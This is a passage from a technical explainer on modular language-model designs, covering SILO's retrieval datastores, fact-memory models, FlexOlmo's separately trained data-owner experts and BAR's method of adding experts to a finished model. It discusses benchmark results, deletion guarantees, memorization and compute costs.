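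Min and colleagues then tried both kinds of retrieval on eight kinds of text. One was code from GitHub, which resembled the permissively licensed code in SILO's training data. That data contained little or nothing like the other seven. The table gives perplexities for six of the eight and the average for all eight.

| Test text | SILO, weights alone | SILO, passages in the prompt | SILO, mixed predictions | Pythia, weights alone |
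|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code from GitHub | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Company emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Average of eight | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, mixing predictions closed 91% of the gap between SILO and Pythia, while putting passages in the prompt closed 27%. The first figure drops to 78% without the clinical notes, where SILO did far better than Pythia. Books gained least, with 28% of the gap closed, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep novels out of the weights without losing much performance.

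The test also favored SILO in two ways. For each kind of text, SILO used a separate datastore built from that domain's own training data, whereas a system in public use would have to search everything or guess which domain to search. Pythia had no datastore, though it benefits from one too. When both models had retrieved news passages in the prompt, Pythia, which was trained on more varied text, was still ahead, with a perplexity of 8.2 on a validation set compared with SILO's 14.8.

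Min and colleagues replaced parts of SILO with Pythia to find the source of the remaining gap. Using Pythia for the model's own predictions helped a great deal, but using it to compute the search vectors helped little. SILO was better at recognizing similar passages in unfamiliar text than at continuing them. This explains why putting passages in the prompt helped SILO less, since that method relies on the model's own predictions throughout.

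### Deleting a passage, and naming one

SILO's developers also tested deletion on the seven Harry Potter novels. They measured perplexity on each novel, once with a datastore that contained the other six and once with a datastore that contained none of them. The average was 12.9 with the other novels, 16.5 without them, and 17.4 with the weights alone. Deleting the novels therefore removed most of the datastore's benefit, and the remaining gain came from other books. The deletion used no unlearning algorithm and could not damage the weights.

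The guarantee covers only the stored copies, because the weights may have learned the same story from other text. For example, the version of SILO trained partly on attribution-licensed text had 37 billion tokens of Wikipedia in its training data, enough to include plot summaries of famous novels.

With a datastore, people can identify the text behind a prediction. While predicting a passage from the sixth Harry Potter novel, SILO gave a high probability to "Azkaban", the name of a prison, and its top match was a passage from the fourth novel that continues with the same word. When the system mixes predictions, people can also calculate how much a passage contributed. In the lighthouse example, the novel supplied 0.365 of the 0.375 probability for "Edda". The share that comes from the weights isn't labeled with its source. Tracing it is a much harder problem, which the makers of Steerling-8B,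 a model built around named concepts, have taken on.

A datastore has a legal disadvantage because it plainly contains copies of the text. OpenAI could argue in court in Munich that its weights hold no copies of song lyrics, but a company that keeps the lyrics in a datastore could not make that argument. Min and colleagues accept that SILO does not remove the need for permission and does not by itself stop the model from reproducing stored text. They argue, however, that being able to credit and delete a source would strengthen a fair-use defense in the United States.

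### Slower answers, and skills that stay behind

Searching a datastore slows the model down. On one graphics card, SILO processed 1,829 tokens of Wikipedia per second using only its weights. Adding passages to the prompt from a datastore of 1.2 billion tokens cut this to 420, and mixing in predictions from a datastore of 410 million tokens cut it to 32. The machine had a slow disk, which exaggerates the difference. With a datastore of about a billion tokens, a rougher search raised the speed from 27 to 71 tokens per second and increased perplexity only from 14.2 to 14.6.

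A more basic limit is that a stored passage can supply a fact but not the ability to use it. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, found that models with nearest-neighbor datastores do well on tasks that depend on memory but struggle to combine several pieces of information, even when the search finds the right passages. Suppose one stored passage says that Edda was born in 1901 and another says that the lighthouse closed in 1950. If asked how old Edda was when the lighthouse closed, the system needs to produce "49", but that number may not appear as the next word after either passage. Placing both passages in the prompt helps only if the model has already learned to subtract. A collection of worked mathematics is therefore less useful in a datastore than as training data, and its owner may prefer to train an expert on it, as FlexOlmo's data owners do.

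### Moving facts into a database

Researchers have since tried training models to look up facts. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) used a language model to mark facts in Wikipedia and copied 54.6 million of them into a database, each as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date and August 15, 1769. They then trained a model to write a query where a fact was due and to continue from the value it got back, but not to predict the value itself. With 382 million weights, the model scored 31.9 on the accuracy of the biographies it wrote, compared with 14.0 for an ordinary model trained on the same text.

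Entities and relations cannot express every fact, so Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, stored short stretches of the original text instead, each linked to its source document. Their model searches with its internal vector and does not have to write out a query. If M is the set of positions that hold marked facts, the part of the loss that teaches the model to predict text is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over the positions t outside M.

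The model, which has 360 million weights and a database drawn from Wikipedia, answered 21.7% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a hard test of factual knowledge. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data, answered 1.3%.

Both teams tested deletion on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. After they removed the chosen authors' entries, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about those authors from those of a model that had never seen them, and its other abilities did not suffer. But invented authors are an easy case, because no other text mentions them. For real facts, a better test is to switch the database off and compare the model with an ordinary one. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model of Feldman and colleagues scored 9.2 without its database, about half the ordinary model's 18.6. On PopQA, which asks about obscure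 people and works, it scored 17.3 against 18.9, so its weights seemed to hold nearly as much of this knowledge as the ordinary model's. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the weights.

A novelist would also object that these models skip only the marked facts during training and still learn from all the prose around them. Deleting a book's entries would remove names and dates but leave whatever the weights had learned from its sentences, whereas SILO keeps the book's whole text out of the weights.

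Neither team has gone beyond small models. Others attach databases to models that already exist. *KARLA* (2026) is for users who want a model to answer from their own database. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) adds several kinds of memory to models with seven and eight billion weights, which requires about 1,800 GPU-hours of one-time computation. *KARLA* cites an estimate that a model can store about two bits of fact per weight. At that rate, 360 million weights could hold at most 90 megabytes, which is a good reason to store facts elsewhere even if none ever need to be deleted.

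### Memories that are no longer text

Much recent work keeps a separate memory but fills it with trained weights instead of text. *MLP Memory* (2025) still mixes two predictions, but replaces the datastore with a neural network trained to imitate the retriever. As with other neural networks, nobody can delete a passage from its weights.

At Apple, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, sorted 3.2 billion documents by topic into a tree with 65,536 groups at the finest level, and gave the groups their own blocks of weights. For each input, the system adds only the matching blocks to a small model that is always active. This greatly improved recall of rare facts. A model with 1.4 billion weights went from 17% to 83% correct on the atomic numbers of the least-mentioned chemical elements. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that data owners could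 own, restrict or delete the blocks that correspond to their data. But even the finest groups contain about 49,000 documents on average, and every document also trains the small model's shared weights.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has used a related design in a large released model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a set of tables whose rows the model looks up using the last few tokens. A gate then reduces the effect of rows that do not suit the context. Compared with a mixture-of-experts model of the same size that used the same amount of computation, Engram scored 1.9 points higher on TriviaQA and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. The researchers attribute this to the early layers no longer having to piece together familiar names and phrases, which leaves more of the network free for reasoning. If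 they are right, a memory built for fixed knowledge also contributes to skills.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash keeps 40% of its stored weights in such tables. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the tables to zero lowered accuracy on PopQA by 36.8 points, from about 52%. The answers remained well formed, but the facts were wrong. This is strong evidence that much of the model's factual knowledge depends on tables that someone can switch off. However, switching them off can't selectively remove what the model learned from one book. Every document that contains a phrase trains the same rows, and the tables are too small to give each phrase its own row, so unrelated phrases can share one.

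## FlexOlmo: experts trained by separate data owners

A hospital, a newspaper and a publisher of mathematics textbooks might all want a language model trained on all three of their archives, but none is willing or legally able to share its own. A datastore is little help, because whoever runs it needs the text, and stored passages supply facts but not skills. FlexOlmo, which Ai2 released in July 2025, lets each owner train an expert on its own computers and share only the weights. According to Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo*, owners can also "deactivate data at any time".

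Federated learning is the established way to train on data that stays with its owners. Each participant computes an update to a common model from its own data, a server combines the updates, and this repeats many times. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, say that few developers use it for language models because synchronizing the participants takes substantial resources and the resulting model is worse. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026), in *MetaMoE*, add that the repeated updates can leak private data. Federated learning also produces a monolithic model, so a participant that leaves can't withdraw its contribution. In FlexOlmo, each owner trains once, independently and at a time it chooses, and the result remains a separate part of the model.

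### Three earlier designs

In *DEMix Layers* (2021), Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues replaced every feed-forward network in a model with eight parallel ones, called experts, one for each kind of text, such as court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. During training, a document's label determined which expert processed it, so there was no router to train. For unlabeled text, the system estimated how likely the text was under each expert and mixed the experts accordingly.

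In Gururangan and colleagues' smallest model, switching off a domain's expert raised perplexity on that domain from 18.2 to 28.5 on average. A model retrained without the domain scored 30.6, so switching off the expert had most of the effect of retraining. But the attention layers and token vectors had learned from all eight domains, and Gururangan and colleagues say that removing an expert does not guarantee that the model has forgotten the domain. Because these weights were shared, the experts for all eight domains also had to be trained at the same time, in one system.

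*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) shares no parameters between its domain models. It trains a seed model, copies it, and trains each copy in full on one domain, then runs the copies side by side and mixes their predictions. Deleting a copy removes everything the system learned about that domain, provided the seed model never trained on it. After the matching copy was deleted, average perplexity on the deleted domain was 26.6 when the seed had trained on all eight domains and 29.6 when it had trained only on Wikipedia, presumably because the Wikipedia seed had learned less about the domain to begin with.

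Running several complete models takes a lot of compute. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, add that a developer can't carry out post-training without a single unified model. They combined separately trained copies into one MoE model, using the copies' feed-forward networks as experts and averaging their remaining weights. They then trained the whole model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens. It averaged 47.9 on their benchmarks, compared with 43.4 for the same copies running side by side.

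This last stage needs all the data in one place, and it lets every source influence the shared weights again. However, it did little to improve the experts themselves. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues froze the experts during joint training in a shorter run, the average score was 34.7, the same as without freezing. Joint training mainly provided a router and attention layers that suited all the experts. FlexOlmo tries to get these without pooling the data.

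### Training beside a frozen model

Shi and colleagues start from a public model, trained on text that they treat as free for anyone to use. Each data owner downloads it and gives every block two experts, both copies of the public model's feed-forward network. The owner freezes one copy and the attention layers, then trains the other copy on its own data by ordinary next-token prediction. While it trains, each block computes

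y = α_pub·M_pub(x) + α_i·M_i(x),

where M_pub is the frozen public expert, M_i is the owner's expert, and the router sets the two weights α for each token.

Each owner's expert therefore learns to work in a mixture with the same public expert and the same attention layers. Shi and colleagues call the frozen model an anchor. Their idea is that experts that all work with the anchor will also work with one another, even though they have never run together, but this is not mathematically guaranteed. When they let the copies train freely instead, the copies drifted too far apart to combine well.

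### Joining the experts

Each expert has its own row rᵢ in the router's matrix, so each owner can train its row separately. The expert's score for a token's vector x is

sᵢ = rᵢ · x.

To create its row, an owner runs 1,000 of its documents through GritLM-7B, an existing model that turns a document into a vector. The average of these vectors is the row's starting value, which ties the row to the owner's subject from the beginning. The owner then trains the row along with its expert, while the public expert's row stays frozen. To join the experts, a developer puts them into one model and stacks their rows, without further training.

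Freezing the public row keeps the scores comparable. If every owner could change it, a score of 3 from the newspaper and a score of 3 from the hospital would be on different scales. But the newspaper's row is still trained only to score higher than the public row on news, and never alongside the hospital's row. Many different rows would meet that goal, including some that also score high on medical text.

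Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative bias bᵢ to each owner's score, so that an expert beats the public one only when

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x.

A bias of −0.5 lowers an expert's score on a token from 2.3 to 1.8, so the expert no longer beats a public expert that scores 2.0. It has to fit its own kind of text more closely to be chosen. The bias is meant to make the newspaper's row separate news from all other text, not just from the public text.

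In this example, a joined model has three experts and runs the two with the highest scores on each token. The token comes from a report on an election. The scores are invented and already include any bias, and each expert's output is a single number instead of a vector. The router turns the scores of the two selected experts into weights that add up to 1. If the news expert scores 2.7 and the other selected expert scores 2.0, the news expert's weight is e^2.7/(e^2.7 + e^2.0), or about 0.67.

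| Expert | Score | Output | Weight with all three | Weight without the news expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 2.0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| News | 2.7 | 4 | 0.67 | – |
| Mathematics | 1.4 | 2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Combined output | | | 3.0 | 1.4 |

To remove the news expert, a developer deletes its weights and its row. The other two scores in this block stay the same because neither depended on the news row. Scores in later blocks can change because those blocks now receive different vectors. The model always runs two experts, so it now runs the mathematics expert instead, even though that expert has learned nothing about elections. The combined output is the same as if the newspaper had never contributed an expert.

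### Tuning the router on public look-alikes

The joined model works as it is, but its rows have never been compared with one another during training. Shi and colleagues offer an optional stage for this. The owners can't share their data, so each looks for public documents that resemble it. An owner trains a small classifier to tell 250,000 of its own documents from 250,000 public ones, which it did with over 95% accuracy for every set. The owner then picks the public documents that the classifier rates as most likely to be the owner's. These amount to far less than 1% of the closed set, too little to train an expert on but enough to help the router. A developer then tunes all the rows on five billion tokens of these documents and other public text.

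This raised the average score by 1.1 points in both main tests, though in the larger one it lowered the mathematics score from 52.1 to 48.5. Jiang and colleagues think the selection method is part of the problem, because the documents that most resemble a closed set also tend to resemble one another. When they selected more varied documents, FlexOlmo's accuracy in one of their own tests rose from 77.5% to 79.8%. *DistMoE* (2026), which also builds on FlexOlmo, suggests a different cause. While the owners train their experts, nobody trains the public row on public data, so the router may not learn to distinguish public text from private text well enough.

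### Tests on seven simulated archives

Shi and colleagues assembled seven collections to stand in for closed archives: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit. The largest was creative writing, with 202 billion tokens, and the smallest was Reddit, with 10 billion. The researchers used a classifier to find the news and creative writing in a web crawl, and kept both out of the public training set. The public model had 7 billion weights and trained on one trillion tokens, which took three days on 512 GPUs. Each expert then trained on 50 billion tokens. The complete model has eight experts and 37 billion weights. Four experts run for each token, so 20 billion weights are active at a time.

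A smaller test used the public expert and three others, for mathematics, code and educational texts, on 24 tasks. The average covers eight groups of tasks, two of which the table shows separately.

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Model trained further on mathematics | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Model trained further on code | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
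| Weighted average of the models' weights | 42.2 | 18.5 | 14.8 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Trained on pooled data, same computation | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Trained on pooled data, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

Branch-Train-Merge was the best of the earlier methods. Branch-Train-MiX scored only 40.0, but Shi and colleagues had to run its joint training stage on public data alone because the test's rules prohibited pooling the closed datasets.

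The last two rows show an MoE model that started from the same public model and then trained on the combined data. With the same computation as FlexOlmo, it processed only half the data and scored 1.5 points lower. With all the data, it needed about twice the computation and scored 3.7 points higher. Neither comparison holds both data and computation fixed, so the effect of keeping the archives apart remains uncertain. The NULLs designers object that separate experts can't learn from one another's data, and the higher score is at least compatible with that.

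FlexOlmo's weak point is code, where it scored 17.3, below both Branch-Train-Merge and the model trained only on code. The scores only partly support Shi and colleagues' claim that FlexOlmo matches or beats the specialists on the tasks where specialists do well. In the full test with all eight experts, it beat the news specialist at writing news (80.7 to 77.7) and the academic specialist on scientific papers, but lost to the specialists in code (17.2 to 21.0), poetry (62.2 to 67.5) and mathematics (48.5 to 53.1).

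The researchers also removed parts of the recipe to see which ones mattered, starting from the version without router tuning:

| Version | Average | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Complete recipe, no router tuning | 46.7 | 51.5 |
| No negative bias | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| No bias, and rows not started from document vectors | 44.4 | 44.9 |
| No coordinated training with the anchor | 38.8 | 19.3 |

Training beside the anchor makes by far the largest difference. Without it, the joined model is barely better than the public one. The effect of the bias is less certain, because the test used only 100 questions per subtask and a difference of 0.9 points could be partly chance. When Shi and colleagues started the rows from the public model's internal vectors instead of GritLM's document vectors, the coding score fell from 18.2 to 8.7.

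*FlexOlmo* also reports a more demanding comparison with OLMo-2 7B, a finished monolithic model from Ai2. The three-expert model in this comparison has a public expert, built from the checkpoint that OLMo-2 had reached after four trillion tokens, and experts for mathematics and code. After the same amount of further training, it averaged 52.8 and OLMo-2 averaged 49.8, but it needs 2.5 times as much computation to run. It also needs more memory, because all the experts have to be loaded even when only some of them run. *FlexMoRE* (2026), which makes some of the experts smaller, calls this memory requirement a major drawback of FlexOlmo.

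Outside tests suggest that the advantage of FlexOlmo's recipe depends on how different the archives are. Jiang and colleagues first applied it to a Llama model with eight billion weights and three sets of commonsense questions. It averaged 77.5%, behind Branch-Train-Merge at 79.8% and a plain average of the experts' weights at 80.5%. On an image model tested with pictures of pets, flowers and land seen from satellites, FlexOlmo scored 92.9%, Branch-Train-Merge 90.3% and averaged weights 74.2%. This is probably because experts trained on similar questions keep weights that are close enough to average, while training on pets and satellite pictures moves them too far apart. Jiang and colleagues were promoting their own method, which scored higher than these in both tests. Still, a group of newspapers might gain less from FlexOlmo than a newspaper and a hospital would.

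### Where the 41% comes from

Shi and colleagues report that FlexOlmo improves on the public model by 41% on average, a figure repeated in press coverage such as The Decoder's *FlexOlmo enables organizations to collaboratively train LLMs without data sharing*. They do not give the formula for this figure, and their published averages imply a smaller gain. The average rose from 36.9 to 47.8 (29.5%) in the four-expert test and from 42.4 to 52.4 (23.6%) in the full test, which covered 31 tasks in 11 groups.

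Other ways of averaging don't produce 41% either. Counting each of the 31 tasks equally, instead of each group, gives about 17%. Averaging the groups' percentage gains in the smaller test gives nearly 280%, because the coding score rose from 1.0 to 17.3. The other headline figure, a 10.1% gain over Branch-Train-Merge, does follow directly from the averages in both tests.

The choice of average matters so much because the gains are very uneven. Mathematics and code account for two-thirds of the rise in the smaller test and about half in the full one. The public model had trained on general web text and could do little of either, so training on almost any mathematics or code would have helped. Scores on the nine general multiple-choice tasks rose only from 68.7 to 70.8.

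The gain on the MMLU exam questions also needs some caution. The researchers chose which Reddit forums to include by searching with queries adapted from MMLU's test questions, then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the posts as exam questions. The MMLU score rose from 55.9 to 60.4 in the full test. But it also rose from 57.0 to 59.9 in the smaller test, which had no Reddit expert, so the Reddit data can't explain most of the gain.

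### What opting out removes

If nobody tunes the router after joining the experts, deleting the newspaper's expert and its router row removes the closed archive's influence exactly, which meets the standard of the retraining baseline. This is because no weight in the public model or in another owner's expert depended on that archive. The conclusion follows from how the owners trained the parts, not from a test of the model's behavior.

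Shi and colleagues ran such a test with the news expert. Without the expert, the model became worse at writing news, but according to The Decoder, the published chart shows almost no change in scores on general multiple-choice questions, code and mathematics. For the news task, the model continued short articles from their first 32 tokens, and a Llama model graded the results for journalistic quality, coherence and fluency. This measures how well a model writes news, not whether it remembers particular articles. The public model scored 76.0 on the same task without a news expert. A newspaper would learn more from the memorization tests in MUSE, which is also the source of the news task's articles.

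Router tuning weakens the guarantee, though this is an inference that Shi and colleagues do not test. The newspaper's look-alike documents are public, but a classifier trained on the newspaper's archive chose them, so the choice carries some information about the archive. The tuning then adjusts every row, including the public one and the hospital's, while the news expert is running. Deleting the newspaper's row when it leaves does not undo the adjustments to the other rows. The trace is probably faint, since a row contains only 4,096 numbers per block and the documents are public. A developer who wants an exact removal can go back to the untuned rows, which lowers the average score by about one point, or repeat the tuning without the newspaper's expert and documents. Repeating the tuning takes five billion tokens, a tenth of what a single expert needs.

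Copies in the public data are a bigger problem. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to keep news out of their public set, but it will have missed some. A real project would probably have more leakage, since earlier web crawls will have collected many of a newspaper's articles, and other sites quote or reprint them.

Ai2 has published a FlexOlmo model for anyone to download, and opting out also doesn't remove an owner's expert from copies that have already been downloaded. The promise that owners can deactivate their data at any time therefore holds only if whoever runs the model cooperates. An owner could try to keep its expert on its own servers, but the router chooses experts separately in each of the model's 32 blocks, so each token might need up to 32 round trips to those servers.

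Each expert is also trained on a whole archive, so when a single novelist withdraws, the publisher has to retrain its expert to keep the other novels. Retraining takes 50 billion tokens, 5% of what the public model needed, and no other owner has to do anything. For a company in Suno's position, facing an order over six works, retraining one expert would be much better than replacing the entire model, as long as the works were only in that expert.

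Ai2 also says that owners will "receive attributions whenever data is used for inference". The router shows which experts ran, but four of the eight run on every token whatever its subject, so the fact that an expert ran is weak evidence that its data mattered. The router's weights give a little more information, but they can't identify a document within the archive.

### What the weights give away

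Sharing an expert trained on private documents might reveal some of their text. To measure this, Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and had it generate the next 256 tokens ten times. They counted a document as extracted if at least one attempt was 90% similar to the original, based on the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other. To check that the attack worked, they also ran it on a model trained 100 times on a small dataset, where the attack extracted 60% of the documents.

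| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, no mathematics data | 0.1% |
| Ordinary model trained further on mathematics | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert | 0.7% |

The public model's 0.1% comes from texts so predictable that a model can complete them without having seen them. FlexOlmo's rate is lower than the ordinary mathematics model's, probably because other experts also contribute to its output. Ai2's announcement gives only the 0.7%. The 1.6% may be a better guide for an owner deciding whether to share an expert, because anyone with the expert's weights could change the router so that the expert dominates the output.

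Shi and colleagues consider their rates a likely upper bound because they chose mathematics, which they describe as the smallest of the seven sets, and its expert saw the data about three times. But they list Reddit at 9.9 billion tokens and mathematics at 20.3 billion. At 50 billion tokens of training, the Reddit expert would have seen its data about five times, and models generally memorize repeated text more readily. The researchers also used only one kind of attack and did not test whether an attacker could tell if a particular record was in the training data, which would matter more to a patient.

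The router row also reveals something about the owner's data. Jiang and colleagues object that it exposes the average vector of the owner's private documents. This is somewhat overstated, because the owner continues to train the row after setting it to that average. An average over 1,000 documents is also more likely to reveal their subject than the contents of any one document. Jiang and colleagues suggest instead mixing public documents into the average, but this may not hide much. With 500 public documents and 10,000 private ones, the private documents would still make up 95% of the average.

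Whether 0.7% is acceptable depends on the data. A publisher might not mind if a determined user could recover seven textbook pages in a thousand, but a hospital could hardly accept the same rate for patient records. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to train their experts with differential privacy. In this method, the training program limits how much any single record can change the weights in one step and adds random noise to each update. The result is a guarantee that the finished expert would have been almost as likely without that record. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible experts,

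P(training on D gives an expert in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives an expert in S) + δ,

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Each owner can decide independently whether to do this, since it affects only how that owner trains its own expert. The guarantee protects individual records and not the archive as a whole, so it would not hide the fact that a hospital's expert had learned about medicine. The noise also tends to make a model less accurate. Shi and colleagues did not train an expert this way, so their results do not show how much of the benefit of a hospital's data would survive.

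## BAR and FlexMoRE: adding and replacing experts in a finished model

FlexOlmo's data owners train their experts to continue text. A chatbot also needs post-training to follow instructions, call software tools and refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a much better set of programming data appears after a company has finished post-training. The company can repeat the training with the new data included, which is expensive and requires the original data and checkpoints. It can instead train the finished model further on code, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while learning new ones.

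In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on FlexOlmo, present a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route). It trains a separate expert for each new capability and then adds it to the finished model. They tested BAR on a general assistant with seven billion weights, based on Ai2's OLMo-2, and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Each module therefore covers a capability rather than one owner's archive.

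### Why freezing the shared parameters failed

As in FlexOlmo, each new expert trains beside a frozen anchor. The anchor is the finished assistant's feed-forward network, and the new expert starts as a copy of that network from before post-training. The mathematics and code experts then go through mid-training on up to 50 billion tokens, fine-tuning on worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. The tool-use and safety experts need only the fine-tuning.

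FlexOlmo's owners also freeze every shared parameter, and this is where the older recipe failed. Ai2's *Train separately, merge together*, the April 2026 post announcing BAR, reports that the reward curve in reinforcement learning was "completely flat". The tool-use expert scored 20.3 on a test of calling software functions, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no such training.

The reason is fairly clear for tool use. Function calls use new special tokens. The embeddings turn each token into a vector, and the output layer scores each token as a possible next one. If both sets of shared weights stay frozen, the model can't learn to read or write the new tokens, however good its expert is. Unfreezing them raised the score to 46.4. For reinforcement learning, Morrison and colleagues offer only the hypothesis that feed-forward networks can absorb new knowledge on their own, but that new behavior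 also requires changes to attention.

BAR therefore unfreezes more of the model at each stage:

| Stage | Embeddings and output layer | Attention and other shared layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Frozen | Frozen |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Trained | Frozen |
| Reinforcement learning | Trained | Trained |

Each expert also needs general instruction data during fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the mathematics expert on mathematics examples alone, its chat score fell to 15.7, compared with 40.9 when they mixed in general examples.

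To merge the experts, a developer puts the anchor and the new experts into one model. The separate training runs produced several versions of the shared parameters, so the developer averages them. Finally, the developer trains only the router, using 5% of the fine-tuning data, sampled from every domain.

### Results with seven billion weights

Morrison and colleagues used 19 tests in seven categories. The overall score is the average of the seven category scores. The table shows five of the categories. Scores in the other two, knowledge and reasoning, hardly changed between the initial model and BAR.

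| Model | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Further post-training of the finished model | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Averaged weights, after mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |
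| Averaged weights, no mid-training | 36.9 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 |
| Retrained, post-training only | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| Retrained, mid-training and post-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

BAR scores 1.3 points higher than the model whose post-training stages were retrained, but this comparison favors BAR because its mathematics and code experts had mid-training and the retrained model did not. The model in the last row is a fairer comparison because it had both mid-training and post-training, and BAR scores 1.4 points lower than it. Almost all of that gap comes from code, where BAR scores 49.9 and the other model 59.6, while the differences in the other categories nearly cancel out.

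The drop in chat, from 48.9 to 38.7, mostly happened before the merge. After fine-tuning, each of the four experts already scored between 38.1 and 40.9 when tested with only its anchor. The scores probably fell because the initial model had been trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions precisely, and this step was not repeated for the new experts. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, the score fell from 77.8 to 66.0.

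Morrison and colleagues argue that separate training protects safety, because in an ordinary training sequence later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code can erode what the model learned about refusing. BAR has the highest safety score in the table, but it is also more likely to refuse harmless requests. On harmless prompts that resemble attempts to trick a model, BAR scored 88.0, while the model with retrained post-training scored 98.8.

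BAR's score of 49.1 also requires all five experts to run on every token. With four it scores 48.2, but with three it drops to 36.8, and mathematics falls from 55.1 to 19.5. BAR therefore gets little of an MoE model's usual saving in computation.

Plain averaging fails completely after mid-training, probably because training on 50 billion tokens of different text makes the models' weights too different. It can work well when the weights have diverged less. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained five experts from one finished model using reinforcement learning alone, then added the scaled sum of their weight changes back to that model. At four billion weights, the merged model averaged 63.7, almost the same as the 63.9 average of the separate experts, each tested on its own domain.

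Many developers use separate training as a step toward a monolithic model. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) calls this a common practice in frontier post-training. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that it trained five experts for a model with 375 billion weights and merged them within minutes. The team then fine-tuned the merged model for 8.6 days, so removing one expert's contribution would require merging the other four and repeating the fine-tuning.

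### Adding and replacing experts

Morrison and colleagues also built the model one expert at a time, retraining only the router after each addition. The overall score rose from 31.3 to 38.9 with the mathematics expert, then to 42.3 with code, 46.5 with tool use and 49.1 with safety. They conclude that the experts do not interfere with one another, and the mathematics average, which fell only from 57.9 to 56.2, supports this.

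That average combines two tests that moved in opposite directions:

| Experts in the model | Competition problems (MATH) | School word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.0 | 75.8 |
| Mathematics, code | 37.3 | 79.8 |
| Mathematics, code, tool use | 32.4 | 80.6 |
| All four | 31.6 | 80.8 |

The model lost about a fifth of its score on the harder problems as the researchers added the other experts. Averaging may be part of the cause. If reinforcement learning on mathematics changes an attention weight, averaging two versions of that weight keeps half of the change, and averaging four keeps a quarter. The researchers also retrained the router each time, so the effect of averaging can't be separated from the effect of retraining in the table.

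Replacing an expert went more smoothly. With an early code expert, trained on older data without reinforcement learning, the combined model scored 33.4 on code. Replacing that expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning raised the score to 49.9, and no other category fell by more than 0.5 points. Similarly, adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 56.2. These replacements also changed the shared parameters, because the new experts' versions of the attention layers were included in the average.

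### The cost of one more domain

Suppose that training on one domain takes one unit of compute, and that a company adds four domains one at a time and later improves its code data. Each time, retraining has to cover every domain, while BAR trains only the new expert.

| Update | Retraining: this update | Retraining: total | BAR: this update | BAR: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add mathematics | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
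| Add code | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Add tool use | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Add safety | 4 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Replace code | 4 | 14 | 1 | 5 |

Adding N domains takes N(N + 1)/2 units with retraining, which grows quadratically, and N units with BAR, which grows linearly. For ten domains, the totals would be 55 units with retraining and 10 with BAR.

The example makes BAR look slightly better than it is. Training an expert beside an anchor takes more computation than training an ordinary model of seven billion weights. If it took 50% more, the four additions would take six units of computation instead of four. The router also needs some retraining after each update. A company that adds all four domains at once saves no computation, because a single retraining run also takes four units. If the company wants a better initial model, it currently has to retrain every expert.

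### What stays behind after deletion

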